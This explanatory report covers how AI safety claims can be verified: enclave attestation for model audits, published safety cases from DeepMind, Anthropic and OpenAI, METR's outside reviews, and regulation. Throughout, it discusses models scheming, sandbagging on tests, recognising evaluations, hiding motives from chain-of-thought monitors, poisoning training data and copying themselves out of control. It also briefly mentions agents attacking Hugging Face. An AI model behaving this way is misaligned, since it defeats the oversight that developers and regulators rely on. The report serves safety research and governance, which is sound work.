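The random number prevents someone from reusing an old quote. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system that lacked this protection. Meta had built it to summarise WhatsApp messages with AI without Meta being able to read them. An attacker who broke into one protected machine and copied its keys could have shown users that machine's old quote indefinitely. Meta fixed this before launch.

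The verifier also needs to know what the record should be. If the software is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can rebuild it and compute the expected record. Otherwise, the verifier learns only that the machine is running some fixed software, and must rely on someone else's account of what that software does.

### Trusted execution environments and GPUs

A record made when a machine starts does not show what happens to its memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that protects the software inside it from the rest of the machine. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The computer's owner can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read its contents.

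Early enclaves could hold only small programs. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold a whole operating system and its programs. Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of their arithmetic. Some recent GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have a confidential mode in which the GPU signs a report on its own state. Software in the enclave can check that report before sending the model's weights to the GPU over an encrypted link.

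The weights are usually too large to include in the software that the machine measures as it starts, so a program in the enclave hashes them as they arrive. The chip's attestation covers that program directly and the weights only through the hash that the program computes.

### Testing a model and checking it later

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect a test to later use of the same model. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives toxic answers, and the hashes below are shortened and invented:

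1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The auditor and the company each check the enclave's signed quote. The auditor then sends it the encrypted test, and the company sends it the encrypted weights. Neither sees the other's files.
3. The enclave hashes the weights as 7c1e and the test as 90ab. It runs the test, and 2.4% of the answers are toxic.
4. The enclave signs a statement linking 7c1e, 90ab and 2.4%, and publishes it in a public log.
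5. Months later, the company loads weights into another enclave to serve customers. This enclave hashes them and stops if the result is not 7c1e.
6. A customer checks the second enclave's quote and sends it an encrypted question. The answer comes back with a signature that links it to 7c1e and to the test result.

If the company had changed a single weight after the test, the hash would no longer match at step 5. The scheme would also detect if someone had accidentally mixed up two versions.

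Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a Llama model of 8 billion weights, and in one test 2.4% of its answers were toxic. The enclave had no GPU, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. They expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. Trask and colleagues give a much lower figure, less than 5%, for an enclave's effect on GPU computing.

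To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the team compressed each weight to 4 bits. Their design lets a company test a compressed copy and serve the original, with a signed record that the copy came from the original. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although the two also ran with different amounts of context. The record proves where the copy came from but not that it behaves like the original, so the company needs a separate argument to apply the copy's test results to the model it serves.

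### What a matching hash shows

| What the signed record covers | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model in use is the model tested | Whether the model is safe |
| Test program and questions | This test ran on this model and gave this result | Whether the test can find the faults that matter |
| Serving software | The machine loaded the approved code | Whether that code has flaws |
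| Standing instructions, tools and filters | They match the approved versions | How the model behaves when people use them in new ways |

A model's hash can match the expected value even if the model has a planted backdoor or behaves well only when it recognises a test. Attestation also covers only what someone chose to measure. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its measurement. A dishonest employee could have used them to run malicious code while the attestation still looked valid. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in total, eight of them serious. Meta fully fixed 16, partly fixed four and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

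The same gap can affect a language model's behaviour. Suppose a company tests a model as a chatbot and then gives it a tool that can run commands on a customer's computer. The weights still hash to 7c1e, but the tests did not cover the model's use of the tool. The company could include the standing instructions, tools and filters in the signed record. But it may change these every week, and each change would require a new test or an argument that the old result still holds. Nobody can measure in advance the web pages a search tool will return.

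### Enclaves in use today

Several companies, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, already sell access to models that run in enclaves, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service (Miller 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a design that can protect users' data, the model's weights or both. These services mainly offer privacy. A safety case would also need a public link between the weights being served and the weights that auditors tested.

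Recent break-ins show how an enclave can work correctly without protecting its users. In November 2026 an attacker ran malicious code at NEAR AI by exploiting flaws in software the company had deliberately loaded. Volunteer reviewers had noticed a missing password in August but missed two other flaws the attacker needed. At Phala, a breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

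In a pilot announced in August 2026, Google and its partners used an enclave to test the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 without Google seeing the questions or the testers seeing the weights. AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI, supplied encrypted questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and judged the answers. No model had processed those questions before. Keeping the questions secret matters because a model that has trained on a test can score well without the ability or restraint the test is meant to measure. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of questions. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the British institute had tried the method on GPT-2 with just five rows of data.

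Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the pilot's limits. Rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the software to check its hash. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation through its own service, so a tester who suspected Google of cheating would have gained less assurance than the method could offer in principle. The scheme also shuts the enclave down after the test, so the pilot did not show which model the public gets.

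Model size is another obstacle. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. An H100 like the one in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2 terabytes would take at least 25 of them. In May 2026, the workshop's organisers judged enclaves generally unsuitable for running such models at scale.

### Checking how companies train models

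Some researchers want to use trusted chips to check how models are trained as well as how they are used. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify that developers follow rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights in its memory, and developers would keep enough information to prove which training run had produced them. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

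Inspectors could detect an unreported run by examining a modest sample of chips. If 1% of a company's chips had taken part in the run, and each kept evidence of it, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part. This works only if the inspectors know about all the company's chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes chips that could enforce rules. Ammann and Dalrymple, two of the four people behind the proposal, also worked on Guaranteed Safe AI. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) outlines the parts, which include an extra "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure around the hardware. In one design, the processor controls the chip's connection to the network, so it could block the chip from joining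 a training run larger than an agreed limit. The processor can enforce only rules it can check, such as a limit on computing, so it could not enforce a rule to train only safe models.

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification for international agreements, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. As with backup programs, extra layers add little if they share a weakness. For example, a leak of one chip maker's keys could defeat every layer that relies on them.

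Other methods depend less on trusted chips. Inspectors can rerun a sample of a model's answers and compare them with the originals, although rounding differences can change the answers even when nobody has cheated. They can measure a data centre's power use, which gives only a rough picture but reveals fewer secrets. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* estimates that this slows computation by several orders of magnitude, though researchers at the workshop reported that the slowdown was shrinking.

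### Making safety cases checkable

Tang wants the public to be able to check the tests in a published safety case. Each deployed version of a model would include its hash in its name. The developer would run the tests in an enclave that keeps complete transcripts, then give an identical copy of the model to a third party to hold. That copy would become public under conditions fixed in advance, for example once openly available models posed greater risks in every tracked category.

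After the release, anyone could hash the copy and repeat the tests. People who had saved answers from the original service could also check whether the released model reproduces them, provided the service had generated them in an exactly repeatable way. Until the release, outsiders could not fully check the published hash. That wait could be long for the most dangerous models, which people most need to check.

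Seth and Sankarapu propose an audit that examines a model's internals in an enclave. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that the model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an activation-patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three in the enclave, within a fixed budget such as a day on one H100, and publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

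The verifier would set minimum standards beforehand, such as an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, and the developer could not negotiate a lower figure. Seth and Sankarapu suggest a goal for 2028 of a 72-hour audit that produces a machine-readable certificate for regulators under the European Union's AI Act. The certificate would list the probe's score, the effect of disabling the relevant parts of the model, and the enclave's hash.

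Such a certificate would make it hard to invent a result or substitute another model, but it could not show that the probe measures what its name suggests. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and small patching experiments feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They call full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights an aspiration, and expect developers to resist giving access to the model as it was before safety training.

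As of December 2026, commercial enclaves and small pilots are running. The 72-hour audit, Tang's scheme, chips that enforce rules, and the systems for verifying international agreements are still proposals.

### Weak points in the chain of trust

Researchers have published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's trusted hardware since 2025. These attacks are most dangerous when the company or country under inspection controls the building where the chips are. *AViD Workshop 2026* therefore recommends enclosures that detect tampering, and states that attestation from inside a hostile state's data centre is not enough on its own.

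Everyone who relies on attestation also has to trust the chip maker. If the secret numbers in a chip leak, or the maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign false reports about any software. The lowest layers of a chip's own software are secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues are somewhat reassured that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for an operator to target one victim. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so this may not satisfy a government that distrusts American companies.

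Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. A user could then insist on matching results from all. Suppose each of three makers' systems has an independent 1% chance of being broken. The chance that a forger could fake all three results is one in a million. But the company has to load its weights into all three systems, so the chance that at least one could leak them rises to about 3%.

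Attestation also depends on digital signatures. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

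The hashes are probably sound, because one of the unaffected standards is built from common hash functions. The signatures are less certain, because current Intel and AMD chips sign their reports with elliptic-curve methods, which the new standards are due to replace, and the public does not know whether the weaknesses extend to those methods. Anyone who could forge the signatures could falsely claim to be running any software, without owning a genuine chip.

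Companies can change the signatures in most software with an update. Replacing those used in attestation may take longer, because the keys and some of the signing code are built into chips already in data centres. Old test results could also lose their value as evidence, since a forger could produce a signed report that appears to date from 2026. A public log offers some protection if independent people keep copies, because they could show that the genuine report existed before anyone could forge one.

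## Published safety cases for frontier models and their outside reviews

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published long arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and outsiders have reviewed these arguments. The reviews show which evidence the conclusions depend on. OpenAI has published guidelines for the safety cases it wants its teams to write before they continue training a model.

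### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

A model schemes if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally. The case is an inability argument, so it would hold even if the model had bad aims.

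It has two steps:

- A scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Phuong and colleagues built five tests of stealth, which means getting around oversight unnoticed, and eleven of situational awareness, which means being able to reason about oneself and one's surroundings, such as who is watching and what limits apply. Some of the situational awareness tests gave a model the chance to work out how its setup restricts it and then remove the restriction. None of the frontier models they tested did well enough to concern them. They inferred that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use.

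The second step gives the case some redundancy, because the conclusion still holds if only one set of tests is wrong. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both is 1%. But if half of each doubt comes from the possibility that the model deliberately failed every test, the chance is more than 5%.

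### The review by Barrett and colleagues

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped to invent for finding defeaters. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for releasing its tests and for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do, but they found serious gaps, beginning with the claim itself.

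The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also did not make clear whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search.

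The reviewers then questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues found that only a short analogy supported this premise, and offered two counterexamples. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when its faulty software placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

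The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, so nobody was trying to hide anything, and Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. A scheming model would have to get its harmful change past the people who approve updates. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single approved change can cause severe harm, and disguising one change might take far less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

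The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model does badly on tasks like these, and weak support to the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had no proof that the model was not sandbagging. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence with the kind of measure Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. The exercise helped them think, but they did not publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

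Barrett and colleagues also wanted DeepMind to state what would make the safety case no longer valid. A reactor operator can say how many years the graphite should last. DeepMind's case depends on its models lacking situational awareness, but the company has reasons to improve that ability because it makes products more useful.

The reviewers judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. It should be judged less harshly if it was a research exercise. DeepMind could fix the unclear scope by rewriting the claim, but it would need different evidence to address the doubts about the tests.

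### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July. Its argument about misalignment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall.

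The danger in question is that a model uses its access inside an organisation to sabotage work or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight routes, including poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself out of the company's control. It also divides misalignment into three kinds: misbehaviour it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each kind, the reasoning has roughly this form:

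risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do if unchecked × chance that safeguards fail

Eight claims support low values for these quantities:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Behavioural: tests of how well models can hide what they do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Behavioural and monitoring: misbehaviour already seen in tests and use |
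| 3. Severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Earlier models; experiments that trained models to misbehave; knowledge of the training process; an alignment assessment that is mostly behavioural and partly mechanistic |
| 4. Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment in particular situations is low | The same kinds of support as claim 3, but weaker, plus a judgement that models lack the necessary ability |
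| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment or misalignment in particular situations | Monitoring |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown misalignment across many situations | Monitoring, with less confidence |
| 7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Expert judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about how hard it would be and who would want to do it, plus monitoring |

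Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to undermine the oversight it uses to assess and control a model. Most of the other claims depend on claim 1 because their evidence that there is no sabotage is that none has been observed. A model that could sabotage work without leaving signs would produce the same clean record.

An invented example shows how much this matters for misalignment that affects many situations. Suppose that, if claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned despite a clean assessment, and the safeguards fail 10% of the time. The chance of misalignment that nobody stops is then 0.1%. If claim 1 is false, the model can deceive both the assessors and the monitors, and the figures might be 10% and 90%, which give 9%. For someone who is 95% sure of claim 1:

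chance of misalignment that nobody stops = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 9% ≈ 0.55%

More than four-fifths of that comes from the 5% chance that claim 1 is false, so stronger evidence for claim 1 would reduce it a great deal. Better ordinary monitoring would barely change it.

In support of Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model that intended harm would probably try several times, that many of its attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would notice at least one and stop the rest. If monitors catch each attempt 20% of the time, independently, the chance that they catch at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the model finds one gap and uses it every time, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one. The argument also offers little assurance when a single successful attempt is irreversible, so Anthropic argues separately about those cases.

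Claim 7 is the hardest to support with tests. Anthropic essentially argues that it thought carefully about how things could go wrong and found these routes. An engineer listing the ways a beam can fail does something similar, but can check the list against a century of beam failures.

### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be very low but not fully negligible. The February 2026 report also rated the risk very low. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept that rating but said the risk was higher than for earlier models and that the company would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low".

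Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change seems to reflect reduced confidence more than any discovery that its models had catastrophic goals. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made Anthropic less sure of one argument under claim 3, that training does not produce severe misalignment unless someone is aiming for it. Anthropic had not yet studied the transcripts of the AISI incident, which involved its own model, Mythos 5.

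The report also disclosed mistakes in training. The blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a good deal of training in which graders could see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If graders reward or punish that reasoning, a model may learn to leave bad intentions out of it. That would weaken claim 1, since the written reasoning is one of the main places people look for hidden plans.

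### METR's review of the August report

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

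If the same methods would probably have produced a "low" rating for a more dangerous model, the rating is only weak evidence that this model is safe. METR's agreement is based on a separate judgement about what the models can do, and it would no longer hold if the next models could do much more.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved one method but kept its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have viewed the evidence for claims 5 and 6 too favourably.

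### Doubts that recur

METR had raised similar doubts twice before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low but disputed how much the alignment tests could show. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its motives without first reasoning about how to do so in its chain of thought, where people would see it. METR replied that training might make hiding motives or recognizing a test a habit that needs no written reasoning.

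The same two problems came up with Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how evaluation awareness affected the results. METR also asked for direct measurements of what the model could do without writing down its reasoning. It said it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. By August, Anthropic's list of its report's limitations included the possibility that evaluation awareness was more common, and covert capabilities stronger, than it believed.

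METR also questioned how Anthropic knew the limits of its models' abilities. In 2025, Anthropic pointed out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and METR accepted this. For Opus 4.6, the main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

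This doubt matters more than its place in the reviews might suggest, because all three reviews rely on the models' limited ability. In 2025 METR wrote that the "very limited capabilities" of Opus 4 made its other worries less serious. A year later, limited ability was METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

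The reviews improved the documents. In 2025 METR's list of significant issues fell from six to three as Anthropic revised its report and answered questions. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, then looked again, found that it might not have been, and changed parts of the report. METR had also arranged to interview employees to check the company's written answers, but had interviewed only one by publication.

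### OpenAI's guidelines for continuing to train

Anthropic and DeepMind wrote about models that already existed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, because developers would gather evidence before release. It also reflects the events of the summer, when models did damage during tests and training rather than while customers were using them.

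OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is complex and hard to foresee. A reactor operator in the same position would not get a licence. The admission is still useful, because it gives readers a reason not to trust OpenAI's safety cases as much as those from industries whose methods it cannot yet match.

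The Chinese journalist Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The team documents how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
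4. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report resembles the counter-cases that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and it addresses the weakness that Haddon-Cave saw in the Nimrod's safety case, whose writers set out to show that the aircraft was safe. How well the report works will depend on who writes it, because a colleague who has only a week and whose career could be affected may find less than an outsider with full access would. Only insiders hold vetoes, so a single determined leader can stop a run, but no outsider can if all the leaders want it to continue.

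According to Bu, OpenAI also wants the senior leader of each run to be accountable for its safety case, with that accountability reflected in their performance review. It wants auditors to have enough access to check whether the case is valid, and the public to receive the findings of investigations into serious incidents. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

### Who may inspect

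In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. The arrangement gives Anthropic no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (春夏冬, 2026).

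Giving up the veto removes one of the main limits on METR's earlier reviews, but Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence shows.

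The value of METR's assessment depends partly on its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the standards for financial auditors. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could take back any authority it has given METR.

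METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that METR's staff are too friendly with the company to find fault. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. It can publish a warning, but it cannot stop a training run. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, can forbid an operator to run a plant, and a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. METR has at least worked with more than one company. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

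The news site that published Bu's account reported in September that OpenAI would also let outside organisations assess safety while it was still training and developing its models. Wider access does not determine what standard inspectors should apply to a company.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) agrees that outsiders could usefully verify safety cases but thinks that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are shared rules for what counts as revenue or debt. AI companies do not make standard claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

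DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined in its published safety case. METR complained in March that Anthropic had never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so no test result could clearly have contradicted Anthropic's claim. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that people can work out standards from it. This is difficult while companies redact the most informative parts to keep them from competitors.

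Auditors could begin with claims about procedure. They could check whether someone wrote the dissenting report that OpenAI's guidelines call for, whether the training team answered it, and whether a run paused when an alert went unanswered. To check whether a risk is "low", they would first need the company to say what observation would show that the risk is not low.

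## Whether behavioural evidence can replace knowledge of the mechanism

The published safety cases for frontier models rely mostly on how the models behaved in tests and in use. Engineers who inspect a crane beam also know how steel cracks, so they can judge what a clean inspection implies about the beam's safety. Nobody understands a frontier model that well, so the conclusion that it is safe has to be based almost entirely on its behaviour.

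Behavioural evidence can replace knowledge of the mechanism for some claims. Seth and Sankarapu doubt that it can support the most serious safety claims, but they accept that it is enough to show that a model has a particular ability, to measure bias, or to set bounds on robustness. If a model writes one working cyberattack, that proves it can write one. A bank could test a loan model for bias by sending it 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the model approves 62% of one group and 58% of the other, the difference is a direct measure of the bias.

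One argument against relying on behavioural evidence alone is that it cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during tests produces the same test results as a model without one. Extra tests do not help if a faulty model passes them all.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is easier than showing that it lacks a motive. A model may fail a test on purpose, but training it on a correct answer can bring out the hidden ability, as it did in the British sandbagging experiment. Nothing similar works for motives, because if developers trained a model to sabotage them and it did, they still wouldn't know whether it had the habit before the training.

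### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not justify the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A company that says its model has no hidden aims could be right, but its test results would not show that.

They apply this idea to 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compare the access to a model that the accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators can normally get. The difference is the audit gap. They measure access on a five-level scale:

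- Behavioural: evaluators send inputs and see outputs.
- Outside-the-box: they also read the developer's documents.
- Grey-box: they see some internals, such as activations.
- White-box: they have the weights, the training data and details of the training process.
- State-embedded: officials carry out the checks using legal powers.

The survey rates an instrument green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if evaluators do not have the necessary access at any scale. It rates 16 instruments amber and three red. Singapore's testing scheme is partly green because tests can check most of its claims, such as limits on bias. One United Nations resolution has no rating.

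The ratings depend heavily on judgement. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is one of the three reds, and Seth and Sankarapu explain how they reached that rating:

1. Requirement: developers must publish a report on catastrophic risk and disclose serious incidents.
2. Assumption: developers can establish facts such as the absence of warning signs of losing control.
3. Accepted evidence: the developer's own reports.
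4. Access: behaviour and documents.
5. Rating: red, because behaviour and documents cannot verify the facts in step 2.

The result depends on step 2, which is an interpretation of the law. By the survey's own definition, the gap should depend on the access in step 4, which evaluators could get if companies gave them more documents. That would make SB 53 amber. The red rating comes from comparing evaluators' access with a much stronger claim that Seth and Sankarapu think the law implies.

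The paper acknowledges that its ratings are partly a judgement, and only four of the 21 were checked against the original legal text. Its overall finding held under different ratings for five disputed instruments, but that test still assumed that the instruments call for proof that dangerous properties are absent.

### What California and the European Union require

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model that evades its developer's control, but the law never mentions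 hidden objectives.

SB 53 deals with deception mainly after someone has seen it. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 15 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". The law still allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework, contrary to Seth and Sankarapu, who write that it has none.

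European law comes closer to what they describe. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, and assess and mitigate "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a detailed justification that the risks are acceptable, including a safety margin. Developers must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Reviewers found no such statement in DeepMind's safety case.

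Developers following the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code lists deception and misalignment as possible causes of loss of control. It also tells developers to minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, and to give evaluators access to activations "as appropriate". The survey nevertheless lists the code as assuming that evaluators have only behavioural access.

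A developer can meet this standard without proving that a model has no hidden aims, for example by arguing that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe or that safeguards would stop it. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October rested mainly on the models' limited ability. As models improve, that argument will become harder to make, and developers will have to rely more on safeguards or on claims about a model's aims. Seth and Sankarapu's complaint may therefore apply better to future safety cases than to the current wording of the laws.

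Regulators have only begun to test the European rules. The European Commission gave developers a year to comply before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The office can also commission independent evaluations, with access to source code, and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The source code would reveal little about a model's aims without the weights and methods for interpreting them.

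The enclave audit that Seth and Sankarapu propose would not show whether a system has hidden aims either, because it covers only claims that a verifier can check on new prompts. They want its three kinds of internal evidence to agree, since any one of them could mislead. If that fails, they think governments should ask developers to prove less.

### Why drug trials work

Medicine seems to offer a strong argument for relying on behavioural evidence. Doctors have used lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, and trials show that it helps, although researchers still disagree about how. Aspirin is a more famous but less clear example. Bayer began selling it in 1899, before modern controlled trials, and John Vane identified its main mechanism only in 1971. Between those dates, the evidence for it was closer to a proven-in-use argument.

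A long record of use can fail to reveal a serious harm. Aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections.

Drug trials work because medicines meet several conditions that frontier models meet only in part:

| Condition | Medicine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Factories control the ingredients of every tablet | True of one set of weights, but developers change weights, instructions and tools |
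| The trial resembles later use | Doctors recruit people with the disease | Developers can replay real requests, but users find new tasks and some attack the model |
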